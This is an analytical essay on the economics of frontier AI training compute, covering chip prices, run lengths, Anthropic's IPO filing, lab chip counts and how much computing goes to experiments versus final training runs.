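A lab can also change chips partway through a training run. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, and they can resume from a copy on different hardware. But they chose the model's dimensions and number formats to suit the old chip, so the new one may run it inefficiently. Changing the method during a run can waste even more computation. OpenAI kept modifying OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, while it was training. When OpenAI started again from scratch with the final design, it needed only 20% of the training to get a program that beat the original 98% of the time. A lab that continues an old run avoids repeating computation, but it may be left with design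 mistakes that a fresh start would remove.

On finishing early, Sevilla and colleagues reply that labs start their runs at many different times, so the largest new model in any quarter will come from the lab that started closest to the best date. That is a fair defence of the limit as a ceiling, but a lab also gains customers by releasing a model three months before its rivals, which is a reason to stop well short of the limit.

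The training runs whose lengths outsiders know or can work out were much shorter than nine months. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days and DeepSeek-V3's main phase about 55. Llama 3.1 405B's chip-hours come to about 80 days on 16,000 H100s, and Grok 4's to 51 days if xAI used all 200,000 of its chips. If Epoch AI's trend, fitted to 38 models, continues, frontier runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies about four and a half months of training for a frontier model released in mid-2025, so either Grok 4's run was short for its date or xAI used only part of the cluster.

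### Judging a lab that started early

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s. The run would have cost about $20 million less on H100s, at the same utilisation and mid-2023 prices. That saving is about 4% of what OpenAI projected it would spend on computing, data and staff in 2022, and waiting for H100s would have delayed its most important model by months. The extra $20 million was not waste, because OpenAI could not yet get H100s in quantity.

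A fairer test is to compare the lab's chip with the best one it could have obtained when it had to commit, at the price it would have paid then. By that test, choosing A100s looks sensible.

Later prices matter to a rival deciding whether to catch up. If the rival can repeat a run for half the money a year later, the first company paid extra for a year's lead. We can't judge from the cost of the run whether that lead was worth the extra money.

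### When computing gets dearer

All these calculations assume that computing gets cheaper, but the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that until late 2025 most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall considerably as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and GB200, arrived. By March 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some H100 owners were renewing contracts at the prices they had agreed two or three years before.

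The increases continued through the summer. Between January and October 2026, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to figures from the data firm Ornn reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) tracked the median prices that 75 providers posted for three age groups of chips and found that only the oldest group got cheaper.

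| Price per chip-hour | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, Nebius on-demand | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) | +17% |
| B200, Nebius on-demand | $7.15 (September 2026) | $8.50 (October 2026) | +19% |
| Newest chips, median posted | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | +157% |
| Chips of 2020–2023, median posted | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | +19% |
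| Older chips, median posted | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% |

The 157% figure is higher than the rise for any one chip, because Sarı's medians cover whatever providers were listing in a given month, and faster, more expensive chips joined the newest group after 2024.

The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At Nebius's October prices it cost 1.9 times as much, so it did 1.2 times as much computation per dollar. But H100s were cheaper in September, so a customer who waited until October to rent B200s would have got only about 3% more computation for the same money than one who rented H100s in September.

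Buying hardware also became more expensive. Memory prices rose sharply early in 2026, and according to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices by far more than their costs had risen. Some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, which tightened the rental market further. The long-run fall in the purchase price per unit of chip performance may well resume, but a lab couldn't count on it that spring.

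Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) argued that the shortage was likely to get worse. It estimated how much text the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. It calculated how long each request spends on arithmetic and on moving data in and out of memory, then adjusted the result to match 111 benchmark tests. By this estimate, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones, which are common when AI agents write software. Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold a year.

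If both rates continue, the ratio of demand to supply will grow by a factor of 2.9 each year. When a shortage arrives depends on the starting point, which is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the world's software engineers could demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The high estimate is already eight times the supply for very long requests, but demand starting from the low estimate would take more than four years to reach the supply for short ones. Token counts also don't show model size, so part of the tenfold growth may come from small models that need few chips.

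Rents kept rising for five months after the article, as it implied they would. But token prices fell, and in October Bloomberg Opinion described how computing was getting more expensive while AI was getting cheaper to use. Epoch AI had expected prices to rise for the largest models while everyday users moved to smaller and more efficient ones, so falling average prices do not refute its argument. Training competes with this use for the same chips, so a lab planning a run has to pay what those chips would earn serving customers.

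An index of B300 rents fell in November to $7.19 an hour, from $7.72 at the end of October, though it was still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The head of the firm behind the index attributed the fall to new American export rules, which left Asian data centres with computing power they had meant to rent to Chinese companies. That extra supply may be temporary, and it may not help large training runs, since the falling prices Musk described, according to IBTimes UK, were only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips.

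When price-performance falls, g is negative, and the bracket in the derivation is negative for every starting date. Each month of delay then makes the run smaller, so the lab should start immediately. With $1 billion and 35% utilisation, a lab renting H100s on one-year contracts could have afforded a run of 7.3×10^26 FLOP at October 2025 prices but only 5.3×10^26 FLOP at March 2026 prices. The price change did not affect the size of run available to a lab that already had its chips.

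Better methods would still be a reason to wait. If methods improve threefold a year and price-performance stays flat, the longest sensible run rises from 8.6 months to 11. If price-performance falls by a quarter each year, the longest sensible run rises to about 15 months. A long shortage would therefore give labs a reason to keep their existing chips on one run for longer.

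## Whether money or delivered chips set the limit

A shortage of money or chips may lead a lab to train a smaller model than it otherwise would, and the two shortages have different signs. A lab short of money spends what it raises within months and trains a larger model soon after investors give it more. It holds little cash and can't afford the chips that cloud providers have on offer. A lab short of chips builds up cash, limits customers' usage, and signs contracts for capacity that will arrive a year or more later. It also pays extra for capacity it can use immediately.

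Outsiders could only guess which description fitted a frontier lab until Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a company to disclose its finances. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and its amendments over the following two weeks show what the company spends on computing and has promised to spend.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

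Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its capacity in any quarter doesn't respond to that quarter's demand. The company wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

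When Anthropic needs more computing than it ordered, it rents the extra at short notice and pays more per unit. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of its computing came under short-term commitments that cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, according to the amended filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Epoch AI puts the quarter's whole computing bill at nearly $10 billion, so about half of it went on capacity that Anthropic had not arranged in advance.

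Anthropic did not disclose the premium, but one deal gives a rough idea of its size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour. The true price is lower because the deal also includes an undisclosed number of Colossus 2 chips, but Epoch AI thinks it may include a large premium over ordinary contracts.

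Meanwhile, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion at the end of June, and they were about $132 billion at the end of September. The newsletter Understanding AI found only two companies outside banking with more cash, Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

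All this fits a shortage of chips much better than a shortage of money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had already reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic also backed its claim of a shortage with $5 billion in spending, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss weeks before its share sale. The company did have a motive to blame its suppliers rather than weak demand, because it was about to sell shares and its quarterly revenue growth had slowed from about 140% to about 45%.

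Anthropic still chose how to divide its chips, so the shortage alone did not determine the size of its training runs. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of the half-year's computing, and that training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, that buys about 3.7×10^27 FLOP, seven times the compute used to train Grok 4. A run of that size would have required Anthropic to stop the rest of its research for six months.

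Taking chips from customers instead would have been expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the half-year was nearly seven times the cost of serving customers, so moving $1 billion of computing from customers to a training run might have cost it about $7 billion in sales. That ratio is an average, and the last customers a lab makes room for probably pay less than the first, but losing even a third as much in sales would make a lab hesitate.

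### Cash with a claim on it

Anthropic could not realistically have obtained enough chips to spend its whole bank balance on one training run. At the same price and utilisation, $132 billion would buy 66 billion chip-hours, enough for about 8×10^28 FLOP, or 160 times Grok 4. Finishing in 90 days would take 31 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were working worldwide at the end of 2025 and expects the stock to roughly triple in 2026. At that pace, the run would have needed more than four-fifths of the world's AI chips at the end of September.

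Anthropic has also promised much of the money to its suppliers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the amendment of 10 November puts these commitments at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

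Subtracting the $70.7 billion leaves about $61 billion, which would still buy 3.8×10^28 FLOP. This may understate what Anthropic could spend, because revenue, which comes to $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace, will cover part of the bill. But the subtraction also leaves out later payments, which are larger. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's $70.7 billion, Anthropic will owe an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. It holds the cash partly in case revenue falls short of that.

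Anthropic can't easily cancel these promises:

| Supplier | Amount | When the capacity arrives | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161 billion | Some in 2026, more from 2027 | No, except on default |
| Google | About $121 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | In full by December 2026 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
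| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters saw a confidential draft with a smaller total of $518 billion and reported that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of that amount whether or not it used the capacity. By contrast, many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

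UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* puts Anthropic's liquidity at $146.6 billion at the end of September, but this includes bank credit lines it could draw on. Using that total to estimate how large a training run Anthropic could afford would count borrowed money as cash without subtracting interest or repayment.

### Money spent a year earlier

With lead times of 12 to 18 months, Anthropic must have ordered most of the capacity it used in the first half of 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when it was a much poorer company. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, half of what it spent on computing. It may therefore have been short of chips in 2026 because it lacked the money to order more earlier, or at least was reluctant to risk the money it had.

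At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay its suppliers. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. A company that follows this rule will usually be short of chips. On a podcast early in 2026, he said that if growth were fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

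Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing is unlikely to set the limit on labs' computing in the near term. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of spending on American infrastructure. Lenders have since committed nearly that much: $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which a specially created company buys and leases to Anthropic, and $15.2 billion for five data centres to house Anthropic's computing.

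The lenders pay out the TPU money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives, so chip deliveries set the pace in that deal. Epoch AI thinks the scarce inputs for data centres are large power connections, permits and an established construction operation, which is why the capacity comes from several developers at once.

I find this persuasive for 2026 but less so for earlier years. Broadcom, which makes the TPUs with Google and profits when Anthropic leases more of them, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The investors who lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection asked for 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. Part of that difference exists because the unprotected investors are also repaid last. Lenders would finance a fast-growing lab at this scale, but mostly when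 a richer company agreed to cover much of the potential loss. Few labs had such a backer in 2024, when they would have had to order the chips for early 2026.

The lead time matters more to an analyst than the exact mix of motives. Money a lab has today can buy chips it will use in a year or more, so analysts should compare the run a lab can afford on one date with the chips it has 12 to 18 months later. A budget from autumn 2026 corresponds to a run in late 2027 or 2028. For example, in October 2026 Broadcom announced a $63 billion deal to lease equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries expected from 2027.

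### Chips and budgets at the other labs

Epoch AI has estimated how many chips the five largest frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, for research, training and customers together:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
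| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's number has the firmest basis, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted power into computing capacity using Nvidia's specifications and an assumed mix of chip generations, which gives about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling.

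OpenAI's spending gives a second check. News reports put its 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion. If its chip count grew at a constant percentage rate from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over the year, it had about 900,000 on average, or 7.9 billion chip-hours. The bill then comes to about $2 per chip-hour, a believable price, so the spending and chip estimates support each other.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips OpenAI had in January for the whole year would have cost about $30 billion, so the company could spend its budget only if suppliers delivered many more. The full $50 billion would buy a training run of 3.1×10^28 FLOP. All of the January chips, running together for 100 days, could have completed about 5×10^27 FLOP, a sixth of that.

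Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which rented chips from others, SpaceXAI rented out its own. In 2026 it turned over Colossus 1, which held about half of its end-2025 chip total, to Anthropic. In 100 days those chips could complete a run of about 9×10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the size of Grok 4. SpaceXAI gave up that capacity in return for rent, and later deals took the total that Anthropic may pay it to $120.5 billion. Counting Colossus 1 towards SpaceXAI's feasible run because SpaceXAI owns it would overstate the run SpaceXAI could do and understate the run Anthropic could do.

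SpaceXAI also had the fewest chips of the five, yet Grok 4 is the largest known training run. The other labs have either kept larger runs secret or put a smaller share of their computing into each run.

At Google and Meta, the parent company decides how much computing the AI lab gets. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, but about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total and that Meta's lab may have a similar share of Meta's chips. DeepMind could probably do a much larger run if Google moved chips from its other businesses, but outsiders can't predict when Google would do that from its cash or its chip count.

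The five labs together used less than half of the world's AI computing, so a lab with enough money could in principle outbid others for the rest. This is the best argument that money still sets the limit, and Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 is an example. But many of the chips are already under multi-year contracts, and providers had sold out of on-demand capacity by the spring of 2026. Some chips are also not yet running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 4 million were not yet in use by then if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or 8 million if they take six. A lab can get a few hundred thousand chips by paying a premium, but nobody has shown that this works for several million.

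### A run that OpenAI could have completed

If OpenAI started the year with 1.7 million H100-equivalents and put 20% of them, or 340,000, into a single run for 100 days, the run would use 816 million chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, each chip-hour provides about 1.25×10^18 FLOP, so the run would total about 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.6 billion, or 3% of the year's computing budget.

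The 20% is a judgement. About half of OpenAI's computing served customers in 2025, so a fifth of the total is two-fifths of what was left for research and training. A different share or duration changes the answer a good deal:

| Share of chips | 50 days | 100 days | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5×10^26 FLOP, $0.4 billion | 5×10^26 FLOP, $0.8 billion | 1.4×10^27 FLOP, $2.2 billion |
| 20% | 5×10^26 FLOP, $0.8 billion | 10^27 FLOP, $1.6 billion | 2.7×10^27 FLOP, $4.4 billion |
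| 40% | 10^27 FLOP, $1.6 billion | 2×10^27 FLOP, $3.3 billion | 5.5×10^27 FLOP, $8.8 billion |
| 80% | 2×10^27 FLOP, $3.3 billion | 4×10^27 FLOP, $6.5 billion | 1.1×10^28 FLOP, $17.6 billion |

The last column is close to Epoch AI's nine-month limit on how long a run should last. The run in the bottom right corner would leave almost nothing for OpenAI's users for most of a year, so it isn't a realistic option. Even that run would cost only about a third of the $50 billion budget, so OpenAI would have run out of chips long before it ran out of money.

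The uncertainty about the number of chips is minor by comparison. The 20% run would use about 7.5×10^26 FLOP at the low end of Epoch AI's range, 1.25 million chips, and about 1.3×10^27 at the high end. Using the same 20% share for 100 days gives about 7×10^26 FLOP for Anthropic and 3.7×10^26 for SpaceXAI.

The calculation also assumes that the 340,000 chips can work together. During training, the chips repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model, and they all need the combined result before they can continue. Inside one data centre they do this over fast links. Links between distant sites are slower and very expensive to build, so chips may sit idle waiting for data, or the lab has to change its training method so that they communicate less often. Labs can train across sites, and Epoch AI's projections for 2030 allow for it, but a lab that hasn't prepared for it can't count all its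 chips towards a single run.

A large training run can need more power than one data centre can supply. At OpenAI's average power use, 340,000 H100-equivalents draw about 370 megawatts, of which perhaps 300 to 340 goes to the computing equipment. The five data centres that lenders financed for Anthropic can supply their equipment with 168, 207, 245, 378 and 430 megawatts. With chips as efficient as OpenAI's, only the two largest could each hold the whole run.

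Anthropic's existing chips are more scattered than that, and of several makes. At the end of 2025 its fleet was equivalent to 1.19 million H100s, of which Amazon's Trainium chips at one campus in Indiana made up about 500,000. The whole fleet could in theory complete about 3.6×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, but the Indiana campus alone could complete only about 1.5×10^27. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software Anthropic has built to assign jobs to Trainium chips, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD across several clouds. This helps it run many jobs at once on whichever chips suit them. Splitting a single run across different makes of chip is harder, because each make needs its own version of the training program and the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones.

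Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic but also compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". An outsider who counts contracted capacity as available is assuming that the supplier delivers it on time.

### Where money still sets the limit

Dividing a budget by the rental price and the length of the run gives the number of chips a lab would need. For a 90-day run at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation:

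| Budget | Affordable run | Chips needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6×10^24 FLOP | 2,300 | DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 |
| $100 million | 6×10^25 FLOP | 23,000 | OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips |
| $1 billion | 6×10^26 FLOP | 230,000 | xAI had about 200,000 when it trained Grok 4 |
| $10 billion | 6×10^27 FLOP | 2.3 million | More than any lab had at the end of 2025 |
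| $100 billion | 6×10^28 FLOP | 23 million | More than the world had working at the end of 2025 |

In the first two rows, money is usually the limit. A start-up or university group with $10 million can find 2,300 chips, since cloud providers rent blocks of that size to many customers, but it can't pay for a larger run. The largest run it can afford is therefore a fair estimate of the largest it can do, apart from the delay in getting a contract. Chinese developers are an exception, because American export rules can stop them from buying chips they can afford.

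At a budget of around $1 billion, whether money or delivered chips set the limit depends on the lab. OpenAI could supply 230,000 chips from its own fleet at the start of 2026 by postponing other work. A newcomer with the same budget would have to find them in a market where providers had already promised most of their capacity, and might wait a year for delivery.

At current rents, a budget of $10 billion or more would buy a larger training run than any lab had the chips for in 2025 or early 2026. The most a lab can spend on a run is the number of chips it can get, times the hours, times the hourly price per chip. Over 90 days, that was about $7.5 billion for OpenAI's entire fleet and about $5 billion for Anthropic's. The other $127 billion or so in Anthropic's accounts could not have made a run on its chips any larger.

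## Why most computing goes to experiments and not the final run

At the start of 2026 OpenAI could have done a training run twice the size of Grok 4's with a fifth of its chips, but those chips were already in use. A lab divides its computing among the final training run of its next model, experiments for that model and later ones, and running its existing models for customers. Until the lab gets more chips, a larger final run leaves less computing for the other two.

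To make part of this choice, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 research projects every month or two, rank them, and allocate computing accordingly. Chen described the process in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), and said the hardest decisions concern projects that the company can't fund.

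### The cost of taking chips from customers

The opportunity cost of a training run is the value its chips would have had in their best alternative use. If a lab's only alternative is to rent the chips out, the opportunity cost is the rental price. A lab short of chips can usually earn more by using them to serve its own customers, who pay more for an hour of computing than the rental price.

OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Each dollar spent on serving brought in about $1.50. Epoch AI uses a reported margin of 40% for Anthropic in 2025, which works out to about $1.70 per dollar spent on serving. At those ratios, chips that rent for $500 million would have earned $750 million to $830 million from customers. At Anthropic's much higher ratio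 in early 2026, they would have earned about $3.5 billion. In every case, additional customers would probably pay less than the average.

The loss is also no more than the price of replacing the chips a run ties up, as long as the lab can find replacements. In 2025, when demand for ChatGPT exceeded OpenAI's forecasts, the company bought extra capacity at short notice for a higher price. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that there would not be "enough compute in the world to satisfy all the demand".

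A large run also leaves the lab with a large model to serve. OpenAI charged developers 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's, and ten times as much for its output, according to Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI was already unsure whether to keep offering the model to developers "as we balance supporting current capabilities with building future models".

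Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains why labs should use similar amounts of computing for training models and for serving them. A lab can often get the same quality of answer by training a model for longer or by using more computing on each answer. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much training cuts the computing needed for answers nearly tenfold. A lab that uses 1 unit on training and 100 on answers could therefore use about 10 on each, cutting its total from 101 to about 20. If ten times as much training cut the computing needed for answers a hundredfold, the most efficient split would give two-thirds of the total to training. The argument assumes that the lab knows in advance how much customers will use the model, which it never does.

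OpenAI's 2024 spending roughly fits this argument, since serving customers cost about four times as much as the final runs. But the argument leaves out experiments, which cost more than serving and final runs combined.

### OpenAI's research computing in 2024

Documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw, show that the company expected to spend $3 billion that year on computing for training and $1.8 billion on serving customers. It also recorded $1 billion for research computing, as part of a larger cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the cost incurred in 2024 at $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training to get an estimate of $5 billion for research computing.

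Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs. A lab pays for a run months before the model comes out, so Epoch AI matched the 2024 spending to models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in February 2025, so a count of models released in 2024 would have missed the most expensive run of the year.

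Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's chips than about its FLOP. Using satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party figure, it estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It assumed 90 to 165 days of training at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. The geometric mean of the two is about $390 million.

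For the other models, Epoch AI guessed the FLOP. Its range for GPT-4o, for example, was 10^25 to 5×10^25. At the middle values, $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, the final runs for GPT-4o, its smaller version, the video model Sora Turbo, the first reasoning models and various updates would have cost only about $60 million in total. Epoch AI's total for all final runs is about $500 million, or 9.6% of research computing spending.

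The accounting assumption makes little difference. If OpenAI spread its research charge over four years, research computing was $7 billion and the share was about 7%. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the share was 12%. GPT-4.5 matters far more. The low and high estimates for it put the share at 4% and 25%, and without it the share would have been below 2%. The 9.6% is therefore for a year with one very large run, and the share could be quite different in a year without one.

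OpenAI also spent $5 billion on what it called training, several times what it spent on the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Chen said in December 2025 that OpenAI uses more of its computing for exploration than for "training the actual artifact". That supports Epoch AI's finding that final runs use a minority of the computing, though Chen's statement would also be true if they used 40%.

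### MiniMax and Z.ai

In March 2026 Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for two much smaller companies that had listed in Hong Kong in January and had to disclose their research computing. They again matched spending to models released one quarter later.

They did not know the utilisation or the price per chip-hour, so they ran a simulation with 50,000 rounds. Each round drew one utilisation and one price at random from plausible ranges, applied them to all of a company's models, and added up the cost. A company probably trains all its models in similar conditions, so drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors cancel and made the result look too certain.

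| Company and period | Research computing | Final runs | Share | Research ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | 4 |

All three ratios in the last column are well above the 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used for the development of a single model. A company's research budget also covers projects that never feed into a released model, which probably explains part of the difference.

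MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generation model. Denain and Wu could only narrow the cost of its final run to between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used a third of the research computing, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%.

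Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high because the company disclosed what it paid outside providers for research computing but not the cost of its own hardware. The percentage also depends on matching spending to models released one quarter later. Epoch AI's figures imply that Z.ai's spending on research computing rose from about $33 million in the second half of 2024 to $183 million in the first half of 2025, so a two-quarter shift could give a noticeably different answer.

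The shares also measure dollars, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next job, than during a final run, when engineers work hard to keep them busy. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, the final runs that took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending would account for about 17% of its FLOP.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit. With only three companies and such wide ranges, the differences between the shares may mean nothing. The evidence that final runs take less than half of the spending is much stronger, since no plausible correction raises any of the three shares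 above half.

### What the experiments consist of

The company figures lump all experiments together. Researchers in France had something better, the logs of the 3,534 training runs with which the Paris lab Kyutai developed most of Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, sorted the runs by purpose:

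| Purpose | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Designing the model and tuning its settings | 71% |
| Debugging and failed runs | almost 14% |
| Safety tests, and tests of what each part of the design contributes | 11% |
| Final training | under 4% |

The ratio of total computing to final training depended on how new the work was. It was about 6.5 for the fairly standard language model inside Moshi and about 40 for the main speech model, which had few precedents. Moshi has seven billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, so these ratios can't be applied to OpenAI. But they suggest why a frontier lab, which tries more things that nobody has done before, would use a lot of computing on experiments. Some of the experiments were also large, as about 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the computing.

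Researchers have also begun to use a lot of computing through coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. For a research staff of 500, the size Chen gave, that comes to $300 million over 250 working days, not far below the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final run. List prices overstate what the computing costs OpenAI, but the heaviest users spend ten times as much as the median. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing to keep these agents for three months.

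### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI very probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but that doesn't make GPT-5 the cheaper project, because the final run is not the main expense. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to the returns from post-training, the phase in which a model that has already learned from text learns to reason and carry out tasks.

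Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more computation for pre-training than for post-training. Then researchers found ways to make tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with rough figures for GPT-4.5 of about $200 million for pre-training, which is half the cost implied by its estimate of the cluster, and $2 million for post-training. Tripling pre-training would have cost another $400 million, and tripling post-training another $4 million. In this illustration, the new methods let a lab get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the original cost.

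This explains why OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the computing for experiments. Post-training methods need specially designed practice tasks and a lot of testing, which takes longer on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI wasn't sure how much that influenced the decision.

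Developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's training run is estimated at 5×10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $80 million at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, or less than 1% of the 2025 figure. The true cost was probably higher because post-training uses chips less efficiently, but even three times as much would be under 3%.

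The balance has since shifted back towards pre-training. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pre-training improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

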